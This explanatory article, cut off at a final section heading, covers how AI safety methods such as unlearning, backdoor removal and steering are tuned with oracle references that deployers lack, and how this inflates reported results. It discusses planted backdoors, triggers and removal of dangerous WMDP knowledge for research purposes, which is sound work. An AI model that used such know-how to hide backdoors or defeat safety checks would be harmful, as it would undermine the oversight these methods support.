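# Tuning AI safety methods with reference models and test signals that deployers do not have

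## How safety methods are tuned, and what an oracle reference is

Developers can try to make a finished AI model safer by erasing dangerous or private knowledge from it, removing hidden behaviour that an attacker planted, altering its internal computations while it runs, or training it to refuse harmful requests. Each method has settings that someone must choose beforehand, and a poor choice can leave the fault in place or ruin the model. Researchers who publish such methods often know things in their experiments that a deployer (the person or company applying the method to a model meant for real use) does not. They may have planted the hidden behaviour themselves, or trained a second model that never saw the unwanted data. If they use this knowledge to choose the settings, the published result can be better than a deployer should expect.

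### Hyperparameters, sweeps and held-out data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output. A hyperparameter is a setting that the person running a method chooses, rather than one the method learns from the data. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Such settings can decide which method looks best. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on sorting product reviews into positive and negative. After thorough tuning, a simple linear classifier reached 91.56 percent accuracy, close to the 92.22 percent of the best neural network in the comparison.

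The simplest way to choose hyperparameters is a sweep, which means listing a few values for each one, running the method once for every combination, scoring the resulting models and keeping the best. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) gave each method 27 trials in *OpenUnlearning*, a toolkit for comparing ways of removing knowledge from language models. For RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of unwanted text, they tried three learning rates, three scrambling strengths and three of the model's sixteen layers (the successive stages through which it processes text), which made 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 models. The selection signal is the measurement used to rank the candidates, which may be settings or versions of a model saved during training.

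Franceschi and colleagues write the task as finding the setting λ that minimises M(A(D, λ), V), where A is the learning algorithm, D the training data, V a separate validation set, and M a measure of error. The validation set has to be separate because training error is a poor guide to which setting is best. For example, if a hyperparameter penalises complicated models, minimising training error would always select the weakest penalty, since a more complicated model fits the training examples more closely.

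Researchers report the score on a third portion of the data, the test set. The validation score is unsuitable because the best of many trials leads partly by luck on the validation examples. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found validation error "strongly biased" once a search had minimised it. Good practice is therefore to make no choices using the test set.

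All this assumes that the validation set can measure what matters. That is true for a review classifier, because the reviews come with labels, but not for many safety methods.

### Four kinds of safety method

Unlearning changes a trained model to remove certain knowledge or behaviour, or the influence of certain data. It uses a forget set, the training data whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, the training data whose influence should stay. The learning rate tends to be the setting that matters most. If it is too low, the model keeps what it should lose, and if it is too high, the model loses much else as well.

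A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by an input pattern called the trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photograph. Backdoor removal methods retrain the network or cut parts out of it. Researchers judge these methods by the attack success rate, the share of attack inputs that still produce the unwanted behaviour. The key setting is how much to retrain or cut.

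Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. It adds a vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it runs. The user chooses a layer and a strength, and the right strength depends on the layer. If the strength is too low, steering may have no effect, and if it is too high, the output can turn into gibberish.

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The balance between refusals and ordinary helpful answers in the training data matters most, because a model trained on too many refusals starts refusing harmless questions, such as ones about kitchen knives.

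The four share a trade-off, because pushing harder tends to remove more of the fault but also more of the model's ordinary ability. A deployer can usually measure the lost ability, since ordinary test questions are easy to find. It is often much harder for them to measure how much of the fault is left.

### What counts as an oracle reference

An oracle reference is a model, label or test signal that gives the right answer in an experiment but that someone deploying the method would not have. Oracle references come in three kinds.

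The most familiar kind of oracle reference is a reference model. In unlearning, this is the retrained model, which is trained without the forget set and shows how the model would have behaved had it never seen those data. Papers also call it the retain model, and *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which calls it a "retain-only oracle", built one for each of its 103 fine-tuned models. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses the term "matched retraining reference" because retraining gives a somewhat different model each time. Deployers lack such a model mainly because it is expensive to train. A deployer who had one could deploy it and skip the unlearning.

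Another kind is knowledge of the hidden failure. An experimenter who planted a backdoor knows the trigger and can count how often it still works, but a deployer who downloaded a suspect model doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

The remaining kind is labelled examples from the deployment distribution, which is the mix of inputs the model will receive in use. A researcher can tune a steering vector on a few hundred labelled examples from the same benchmark that later provides the final score. A deployer more often has examples that someone collected earlier and in a different setting. The difference is a matter of degree, because some deployers can collect and label a sample of their own traffic.

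Whether something counts as an oracle therefore depends on what the deployer has. The forget set is usually not an oracle, since a company that must delete certain records has those records. When the forget set is known, Dorna and colleagues consider it permissible to check the model against it repeatedly during tuning, which would look odd in ordinary machine learning, because erasing that particular set is the whole task. A score on the forget set is then a deployable signal, meaning a selection signal that a deployer could compute from what they have at the time. Dorna and colleagues advise against tuning on "oracle" metrics that assume access to a retrained model.

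### Three uses of an oracle

A study can use an oracle as an input to the method, as a selection signal or as the final score. Dolgova and Stich (2026) show all three uses in one experiment in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. They tried to make an image classifier forget half of its training pictures of couches. The classifier had been trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

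Ideally, the classifier would learn to imitate the retrained model's predictions on the deleted couch pictures, but getting those predictions requires retraining. Dolgova and Stich instead trained a much smaller network on the remaining pictures that most resembled the deleted ones, and had the classifier imitate that network's predictions.

They also chose the settings without the retrained model. To decide how many similar pictures the small network should learn from, they took a copy of the original classifier and gave it one step of gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set. The copy's accuracy on the remaining pictures fell most among those closest to the deleted couches, so they used that group. They set the other hyperparameters by checking that the classifier matched the small network on the forget set and kept its accuracy on the retain set.

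The retrained model was used only at the end, for comparison. It recognised 47.4 percent of the deleted couches, while the unlearned classifier recognised 53.4 percent. Across four measures, the new method differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 6.6 points for the next-closest method.

This last use of an oracle is often legitimate. Researchers have to find out whether a method works, and a comparison made after every choice is final does not help the method. Using an oracle as an input also does limited harm, because anyone who reads the method's description can see that it needs something they do not have.

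Selection is the main problem because it leaves so little trace. The method itself may run entirely on things a deployer has, so that the only trace of the oracle's information is a line such as "learning rate 0.00002, layer 11". Even that line may be missing. Franceschi and colleagues note that it is not uncommon for published results to omit hyperparameters, and they ask researchers to publish the search procedure, its budget and the range of values it covered.

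The best setting depends on the data and the model. Copying the published setting will sometimes work, but a deployer with a different model and forget set can't be sure that it will.

### The selection gap

Suppose that a sweep produces several candidates, and write T(h) for the true quality of the model that setting h produces. An oracle reference picks one setting, h(oracle). A deployable signal picks another, or perhaps the same one, h(deployable). The selection gap is the difference in true performance between the two:

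selection gap = T(h(oracle)) − T(h(deployable))

If the oracle ranks settings exactly by T, the gap cannot be negative. In practice, oracle signals also come from finite tests, so a deployable pick can occasionally beat the oracle's pick by chance.

If a paper's methods section shows that its researchers selected with an oracle, readers have reason to suspect that the result is inflated. To find out whether it is, and by how much, someone has to select from the same candidates with a rule that deployers could use and compare the two picks.

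The gap has two sources, missing information and overfitting to a finite sample. When information is missing, the deployable signal leaves out part of what T measures, so it would misrank the settings even with unlimited data. For example, accuracy on clean images does not measure whether a trigger still works. With overfitting, the signal is right on average, but the available examples happen to favour the wrong setting.

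Cawley and Talbot make a similar division in statistics. They split the expected squared error of a selection criterion into squared bias, where bias is the distance between the criterion's average value and the truth, and variance, which is its scatter from one sample to the next. Missing information resembles bias and overfitting resembles variance, but only loosely, because they were writing about ordinary classifiers whose validation data contained the answer. By their argument, a badly biased criterion can still choose well if it is lowest where the true error is lowest. A deployable signal therefore does not have to estimate T, as long as it selects the same setting that T would.

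Variance is harmful because it shifts that lowest point. In one experiment, Cawley and Talbot drew 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and ran a search on each one that adjusted the hyperparameters step by step. The error that the search was minimising fell throughout, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then rose as the search began to fit chance features of the sample. More data helps. In a related experiment, validation sets of 256 examples gave choices that clustered more tightly around the true optimum than sets of 64 did.

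Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured something close to the selection gap for this source alone. From each batch of 30 trained models, they picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the two models' test accuracies. The validation and test sets came from the same distribution, so no information was missing. The measure differs from the selection gap because the same test set was used to choose one model and to score both, so the test-chosen model could not score lower. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the test-chosen models led by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. When the researchers scored the picks again on 2,000 images from a separate replication of the data set, the difference between the two groups was within noise, so the lead had mostly been luck with one particular test set.

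### An invented example

The method and numbers in this example are invented. A backdoor remover has one hyperparameter, its strength, and the deployer needs clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary inputs) of at least 90 percent.

| Strength | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 94% |
| 2 | 25% | 93% |
| 4 | 5% | 91% |
| 8 | 2% | 80% |

A researcher who knows the trigger can read the middle column. Strength 8 breaks the accuracy limit, so oracle tuning selects strength 4, and the paper reports an attack success rate of 5 percent.

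A deployer sees only the right-hand column. If they choose the setting with the highest clean accuracy, as they would with an ordinary classifier, they pick strength 1. The attack then still works 60 percent of the time, and the selection gap is 55 points. A deployer who chooses the strongest setting that the accuracy limit permits also picks strength 4, and the gap is zero. The remover, the model and the data are the same in both cases, so the gap depends on the deployable rule as well as on the method.

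The cautious deployer had to assume that more strength removes more of the backdoor. That assumption holds in this table, but nobody can confirm it for a real model without the trigger or some substitute.

Even a good rule can select the wrong setting when the sample is small. Suppose the deployer estimates clean accuracy from 200 images. The true figure at strength 4 is 91 percent, but about one time in four the measured figure will be below 90. The deployer will then reject that setting and usually fall back on strength 2, where the attack success rate is 25 percent, a gap of 20 points. With 10,000 images this mistake would almost never happen. The deployer who maximises clean accuracy would still pick strength 1.

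## Earlier cases in machine learning, and how much tuning on the test set inflates results

Several branches of machine learning have had the same problem. Researchers develop a method for people who lack a certain kind of data, then use that data to tune the method. Some researchers have also measured how much the extra data improved the results.

### Semi-supervised learning and oversized validation sets

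Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It is meant for people who cannot afford many labels, such as a hospital with a large archive of scans, few of them annotated by a doctor. Researchers usually test it by taking a fully labelled data set and hiding most of the labels. With SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, many papers kept only 1,000 training labels but used the whole validation set of about 7,000 labelled images. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) objected that anyone who had those 7,000 labels would train on them.

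Oliver and colleagues rebuilt five semi-supervised methods on one network and gave each method, and a baseline that used only the labelled examples, 1,000 trials of automated hyperparameter search. They kept the usual large validation sets for this part. On SVHN, the baseline had a test error of 12.83 percent and the five methods had errors between 5.35 and 7.62 percent, so the methods did help. But the gains were often smaller than earlier papers had reported. For one method, an earlier paper reported that error on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.85 to 12.36 percent, while they found a drop from 20.26 to 16.37 percent. The two studies used different networks, so uneven tuning may explain only part of the difference.

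They then worked out how many validation examples it takes to tell such methods apart. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, gives

P(|V̄ − E[V]| < p) > 1 − 2 exp(−2np²)

where V̄ is the measured error, E[V] the true error, n the number of validation examples and p the largest deviation one will accept. For 95 percent confidence and a deviation of one percentage point, n comes to about 18,400. Three of the five methods on SVHN were within 0.3 points of each other.

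That estimate is pessimistic because the bound has to hold for any error rate. At an error rate of 5.5 percent, the normal approximation gives about 2,000 examples, which is still twice the number of training labels.

Oliver and colleagues also checked this by experiment. They drew ten separate validation sets of each size from the full SVHN validation set and scored the trained models on each one. They could distinguish some of the methods with 1,000 examples, as many as in the training set, but not with 100, a tenth of the training set, which they considered realistic. They also measured each method's difference from a common comparison method, since this could be steadier than the scores themselves if all the methods find the same examples hard. The ranges still overlapped.

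The experiment showed that the selection signal was noisy, but not how much accuracy a deployer would lose by following it. If two methods differ by 0.3 points, a deployer who chooses the worse one loses only 0.3 points. A ten-point difference would make the mistake much more serious, but even a small validation set will often reveal a difference that large.

In *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether tuning is worthwhile under these conditions. They ran 16 methods on four sets of medical images, with validation sets of 235 to 600 images that were never larger than the labelled training set. The test accuracy of all 16 methods rose more or less steadily as the search went on, so the small validation sets were useful for tuning.

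They also compared tuning with copying the best settings from another data set. On a glaucoma screening task, the method MixMatch reached 77.1 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) with tuning and 61.8 percent with settings copied from a set of kidney-cell images. With settings from CIFAR-10, its training diverged. But FlexMatch, another method, scored higher with the CIFAR-10 settings (74.5 percent) than with tuning (67.2 percent), perhaps partly because the copied runs could use the validation images for training. Huang and colleagues did not compare their choices with an oracle's, so the size of the selection gap in their experiments is unknown.

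Oversized validation sets were still common five years after the first warning. Huang and colleagues cite a benchmark with 23,640 validation labels and as few as 80 training labels.

### Choosing a prompt with five examples

Few-shot prompting uses even fewer labels. The user puts a handful of solved examples into a language model's prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Accuracy depends heavily on the prompt's wording, which researchers had often chosen using a large labelled set. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, called this "tuned few-shot learning" and tested what happens when only the handful of examples is available.

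The experiments used nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind of question had about 12 alternative wordings and five solved examples. One selection rule was cross-validation, which puts four of the examples in the prompt, measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been held out once. The other rule, minimum description length, scores how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

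Both rules chose prompts that were, on average, 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt. They closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most of the models, a prompt chosen by cross-validation had about a 56 percent chance of beating one picked at random. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a random pick. A model whose prompt was chosen with held-out data often did better than a larger model whose prompt was chosen from the five examples.

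Perez and colleagues estimated accuracy on 120 test questions and seem from their description to have picked the best prompt on the same questions. If so, part of that prompt's lead is luck. They found a similar loss with ADAPET, which fine-tunes a model on a few examples. Its performance fell by 2 to 10 percent across eight tasks when they chose its hyperparameters without extra labels.

The five examples were too few, but they came from the same distribution as the test questions, so no information was missing in the sense of the previous section.

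### Domain generalisation and an openly labelled oracle

In domain generalisation, the deployer has no sample from the distribution the model will face. The aim is to train on data from several sources, called domains, and do well on a domain that played no part in training. For example, a classifier might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then have to recognise sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, noted that some papers in the field did not describe how hyperparameters were chosen. Those papers may have used the test domain to choose them, though this is not documented.

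Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image data sets. They drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They then chose among the same settings by three rules:

- Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them.
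- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains with each training domain left out in turn, and picks the setting with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this one an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

They limited the oracle to one evaluation of each of the 20 finished models. They chose models using one fifth of the test domain's data and scored them on the other four fifths, so the oracle's choice could not benefit from luck on the scoring examples. The difference in scores between the rules therefore measures the selection gap fairly directly.

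The table shows two of the algorithms. Ordinary training pools all the domains and minimises average error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every domain. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit helps predict its label, but how well it does so varies between domains.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Ordinary training, all seven sets | IRM, all seven sets |
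|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Across all the data sets, oracle selection scored about two points higher than training-domain validation. Most of this difference came from a few data sets, and on several others the choice of selection rule made almost no difference. On Colored MNIST, the gap for IRM was 18.4 points. The search had produced good IRM models, but validation on the training domains did not pick them, probably because models that rely on colour score well on those domains.

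Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore recommended that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to select its hyperparameters, because the algorithm is incomplete without a selection method. They also recommended that researchers who select with an oracle label the results as such and limit how often they consult the test domain.

Tuning can also rely on an oracle less obvious than a test set, such as group labels. Some methods aim to perform well on every subgroup in the data without knowing which group each example belongs to. Researchers may still choose the hyperparameters by accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which requires group labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) counts this as oracle selection for any method presented as not needing such labels.

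### Stopping weak-to-strong training with the true labels

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured a selection gap in AI safety research. They studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained a strong model on labels from a weaker model, some of which were wrong. They reported how much of the performance gap this recovered, from 0 percent if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor to 100 percent if it did as well as it would have with the true labels.

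The setting here is when to stop training. When the gap between the two models was large, the strong model's true accuracy often rose and then fell, because it began to copy its supervisor's mistakes. A deployer has only the weak labels, which contain the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues also had the true labels, so they could calculate how much stopping at the best point would have improved accuracy. They called choosing the stopping point this way "cheating" and said it was not a valid method.

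On 22 language tasks, stopping by the true labels recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping by the weak labels. Stopping by the weak labels therefore gave only about a third of the improvement that stopping by the true labels did. On a harder task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, stopping by the true labels added about 5 points over training to the end, a large gain given that the basic method usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. These figures may be slightly high, since the same noisy test scores were used both to pick the stopping point and to measure the result.

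The size of the gap also depended on the training method, because a method that is less sensitive to a setting gains less from tuning that setting on the true labels. Burns and colleagues tried an extra training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. For pairs of models that were far apart, using the true labels instead of the weak ones to decide when to stop training added 15 points under basic training but only about 5 with the extra term.

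For their main results on the language tasks, they used the weak labels to decide when to stop training. On the other tasks they did not stop early. They tuned their methods' hyperparameters only on models smaller than their largest and on 8 of the 22 language data sets.

### How much tuning on the test set adds when the data match

The best evidence that the worry can be overdone comes from the October 2026 study by Fregonara and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 results the previous section described. They measured how much tuning on the test set affects results. Textbooks forbid the practice, but they list well-known vision and language projects that do it, often because the official test labels are secret and everyone reports results on the validation set.

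They used five benchmarks and eight network architectures on each. Every architecture went through 30 runs. Each run split the data afresh, drew 30 random hyperparameter settings and trained one model per setting, which makes 5 × 8 × 30 × 30 = 36,000 models. They defined the excess accuracy as

Δ = A(λ*test, D_test) − A(λ*val, D_test)

Here A(λ, D) is the accuracy on data set D of the model trained with setting λ. Of the 30 settings, λ*test has the highest test accuracy and λ*val has the highest validation accuracy.

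| Benchmark | Task | Test examples per run (approx.) | Average excess, lowest to highest of eight architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | classifying artificial signals | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points |
| CIFAR-10 | classifying small pictures | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points |
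| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points |

The excess is about as large as we would expect from chance. An accuracy of around 70 percent measured on 509 examples has a standard error of about 2 points, and one of around 94 percent measured on 11,040 examples has a standard error of about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the two rules picked the same setting in almost half of the runs.

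In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the average excess was smaller than the standard deviation of the honestly tuned model's accuracy across runs. This comparison slightly understates the problem with test-set tuning, because the excess is always upward. Averaging over many runs shrinks the variation between them, which goes in both directions, but does not shrink the excess.

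The results on rankings are more reassuring. Fregonara and colleagues ranked the eight architectures on each benchmark by their accuracy when tuned without the test set. When they then tuned one model on the test set and left its competitors unchanged, the model overtook a competitor in 18 of 40 cases. When they tuned every model on the test set, this happened in only 2 of the 40 cases, both between models too close to tell apart. The top model never changed. Tuning on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts, so it was mostly fair to compare test-tuned results with each other, but not with results tuned without the test set.

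The study used random search, in which each trial ignores the results of earlier ones. As Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, a search that learns from previous scores, or a person who keeps adjusting a method after seeing them, could fit the test set more closely. They did rerun one architecture with 100 settings per run and larger data sets, and the excess stayed small compared with the variation between runs.

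A more important condition is that the honest tuner had a good validation set. It was as large as the test set, with at least 500 examples, and came from the same distribution. Perez and colleagues also drew their examples and test questions from one distribution, but they had only five examples, and the loss was 5 to 7 points. The reassurance therefore applies only if the validation set is reasonably large and comes from the same distribution as the test set.

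Fregonara and colleagues model a setting's measured accuracy as its true accuracy plus a chance error that depends on the data set. If the true accuracies of two settings differ by more than the chance errors do, validation and test data will agree on which is better, because both come from the same distribution and each setting's true accuracy is the same on both. If deployment data come from a different distribution, a setting's true accuracy there can differ from its true accuracy on the validation distribution, and the settings may rank differently.

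### When deployment changes which setting is best

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measured how often that happens in biology. They trained small networks to predict the properties of molecules, how well protein variants function, and how cancer cells respond to drugs. In each repetition they trained 48 networks with different hyperparameters and ranked them twice, by error on validation data and by error on deployment data. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

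On the molecular tasks, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77 even when the deployment molecules had chemical scaffolds that were absent from the training data, so a change of distribution does not always spoil validation. On a protein task called Hydrophobic Core, however, the correlation was −0.10. The training and validation data for that task contained only the less fit half of the variants, and every deployment variant was fitter than any of them.

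On that task, the network that did best in deployment typically had a learning rate about twice as high as the network chosen by validation, and layers four times as wide. It also used less regularisation (settings that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). The differences in learning rate and width were consistent across repetitions, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. Choosing by validation was hardly better than choosing at random, with a median squared error of 22.92 against 23.05, and much worse than the oracle choice, which had a median of 20.58. These figures exclude networks in which more than half of the units had stopped responding.

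Extending the search from 8 to 48 trials improved the chosen network's performance in deployment on tasks where the validation ranking carried over, but not on Hydrophobic Core. A larger validation set from the same half of the variants would probably not help there either.

Nagarsekar and colleagues also tested whether harder deployment examples alone would cause this problem. On the drug-response task, they moved the examples that every network found hard into the deployment set and left the easier ones for validation. They expected this to make validation less reliable, but the rank correlation rose from 0.19 on the original task to 0.83 and 0.71 in two repetitions. All the networks got worse by similar amounts, so their order stayed mostly the same.

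They tried replacing validation with another signal that deployers would have, and the result is a warning for anyone who tries the same with a safety method. They scored each network by how strongly its units respond to the training data, with lower scores supposed to be better. On a task involving the enzyme amylase, choosing networks by this score gave a lower deployment error than choosing them by validation in all 20 repetitions. But the networks chosen by score were almost completely inactive and gave nearly the same prediction for every variant. On that task, always predicting the training average happened to produce a low error. The researchers advise checking for such collapse before trusting any rule that favours low activity or low complexity.

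The finding that rankings survive when everyone tunes on the test set may not hold when the training and test distributions differ. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results for Colored MNIST, all nine algorithms scored between 51.5 and 52.0 percent with training-domain validation, but between 57.6 and 70.2 percent with validation on the test domain (the oracle). Averaged over all seven data sets, IRM ranked eighth of the nine under training-domain validation and second under the oracle. The averages were close together, so the exact ranks mean little, but most of IRM's rise came from its 18-point gain on Colored MNIST. The oracle helped most where good settings existed that ordinary validation could not find. A benchmark that tunes every unlearning or backdoor removal method with the same oracle can therefore still favour methods that a deployer could not tune.

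## Language model unlearning benchmarks scored against a retrained model

Researchers compare unlearning methods for language models mainly on the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks. TOFU and MUSE each supply a retrained model and score other models partly by how closely they resemble it. WMDP has no retrained model. Anyone using TOFU or MUSE therefore has an oracle reference available when choosing settings, whether or not they use it for that.

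### TOFU and forget quality

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as birthplace, genre and awards. They fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make such a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 percent of the data) while retaining the information about the others. Because the authors are fictitious, the model cannot have learned about them from any other data.

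Producing the retrained model takes little compute in this design, because the experimenter only has to take the model as it was before fine-tuning and fine-tune it on the remaining authors. A company whose model learned someone's details from web pages during its original training would have to repeat that training. Maini and colleagues also require the work of unlearning to grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out retraining as a solution.

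TOFU's measure of forgetting starts from the truth ratio, which compares the model's probabilities for wrong and right answers to a question q:

R(q) = [average of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) over the wrong answers â] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to answer a, and |a| is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The exponent corrects for length, since longer answers tend to be less probable. The right answer ã is a paraphrase, because fine-tuning may have made the original wording especially probable. GPT-4 wrote five wrong answers per question by changing the facts and keeping the form. The ratio is well below 1 for a model that has learned the answer, and should be nearer to 1 for one that was never trained on text about the author.

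Single ratios are noisy, so the benchmark compares whole distributions. Forget quality, as *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines it, is the p-value of a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. The test uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max over x of |F_unlearned(x) − F_retrained(x)|

F(x) is the share of forget-set questions with a truth ratio of x or less. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test cannot distinguish the two models, and a value near 0 means it easily can. Some papers report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value instead.

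Forget quality falls if the model has forgotten too little or too much. It therefore shows a person tuning the method where to stop, which is information a deployer lacks.

Forget quality is still an imperfect guide to how well a model has unlearned. It is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions. The smallest TOFU task has 40 questions about forgotten authors, and at the usual 5 percent threshold the test would only detect a gap D of about 0.30 or more. The largest task has 400 questions, and there a gap of about 0.10 is enough, so a difference that counts as failure in the largest task could pass unnoticed in the smallest. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared unlearned and retrained models on both the original answers and the paraphrases, and found that forget quality also depended significantly on which were used. Someone who tunes for the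 highest forget quality may therefore match the retrained model on one wording but not on another.

TOFU also has a score, called model utility, for what the model keeps. It combines three measures of answer quality on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A deployer could compute scores of this kind.

### MUSE and privacy leakage

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles from after August 2023. As in TOFU, the retrained model was fine-tuned only on the retain set.

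The benchmark has six criteria. Three concern the data's owner, who wants the model to stop reproducing the text word for word, stop answering questions about it, and give no sign that the text was in the training data. The other three concern the deployer, who wants the model to keep its abilities and the method to work on large forget sets and repeated requests.

The formula for the privacy criterion contains the retrained model. It relies on a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a text was in the training data from how probable the model finds it. Lee and colleagues ran the attack on forget-set passages and on holdout passages, which come from the same source but which the model never saw. They summarised the result as an AUC, a number that is 0.5 if the attack cannot separate the two groups and close to 0 or 1 if it separates them almost perfectly. Then

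privacy leakage = [AUC(unlearned) − AUC(retrained)] / AUC(retrained)

A good leakage score is close to zero. According to Lee and colleagues, a large negative value means that the method removed too little, and a large positive value means that it removed too much. These signs imply that the AUC is the chance that a random forget-set passage scores as less familiar than a random holdout passage. Suppose the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5. If most of the deleted passages still score as familiar under the unlearned model, its AUC might be 0.1, and the leakage is (0.1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.8. If they score as less familiar than unseen text, its AUC might be 0.9, and the leakage is +0.8. An attacker can exploit either kind of leakage, because unusually low familiarity scores for a patient's records also reveal that the records were once in the training data.

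Most of the eight methods reduced verbatim copying and factual knowledge to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

A deployer might replace the retrained model with the assumption that its AUC would be 0.5. This works if the forget set and the holdout set come from the same distribution. Lee and colleagues split their news articles at random, so the assumption is reasonable there, though they note that the two sets sometimes differ for other reasons. A deployer seldom has a matching set of unseen text, so Dorna and colleagues count such a holdout set as an oracle resource too. They made one for TOFU by rerunning the procedure that generated its fictitious authors, but nobody can do this with a real person's records.

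Privacy scores of this kind are also fragile. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve unlearning measures on models whose training they knew. The four membership attacks separated models that had learned the forget set from models that had not, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.93. But compressing unlearned models to 4-bit precision, which adds no knowledge, often changed the attacks' results as if forgotten data had come back. On a stability scale from 0 to 1, the attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.61, while the most stable of the twelve measures scored 0.95.

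TOFU and MUSE use the retrained model for the final score. A study that reports this score may also have used the retrained model to choose its learning rate or number of training passes, but readers cannot conclude that it did unless the paper says how it chose these settings.

### WMDP and the choice of layer

WMDP tests whether a method can remove dangerous knowledge, using 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The method starts from a public model, such as Zephyr-7B, that learned the material during its general training. No retrained model exists for comparison. Making one would require repeating that training without the dangerous texts.

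*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) explains that the usual target is instead the accuracy of random guessing. Each question has four options, so the target is 25 percent. Deployers can use this target, but it is only a rough substitute for a retrained model, which might score above 25 percent by ruling out implausible options.

The risk on WMDP is that someone could tune a method on the test questions and then report accuracy on the same questions. RMU, the method introduced with the benchmark, needs a layer and a strength, and both could be chosen this way. The questions are not an oracle reference, because they are public and deployers can tune on them too. But they are only a sample of what the developer wants to remove, and the best setting for 1,273 biology questions may not be the best for other dangerous facts in biology. Such a mismatch is harder to notice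 because the forget set includes the scientific papers used to write the biology questions.

Later studies often copy the original layer. Shkabrii and colleagues used layer 7 because RMU's inventors had chosen it and it is the default in the OpenUnlearning toolkit. This does not explain which signal was originally used to choose layer 7. If the test questions influenced that choice, everyone who copies the setting benefits from them without knowing it, but that influence is only suspected, not documented.

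The best layer also varies between models. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tuned RMU on TOFU and chose layer 9 for Phi-1.5 and layer 21 for Llama-2-7B. A deployer with a new model therefore cannot rely on layer 7 and needs some signal for choosing the layer.

### Tuning under the OpenUnlearning rule

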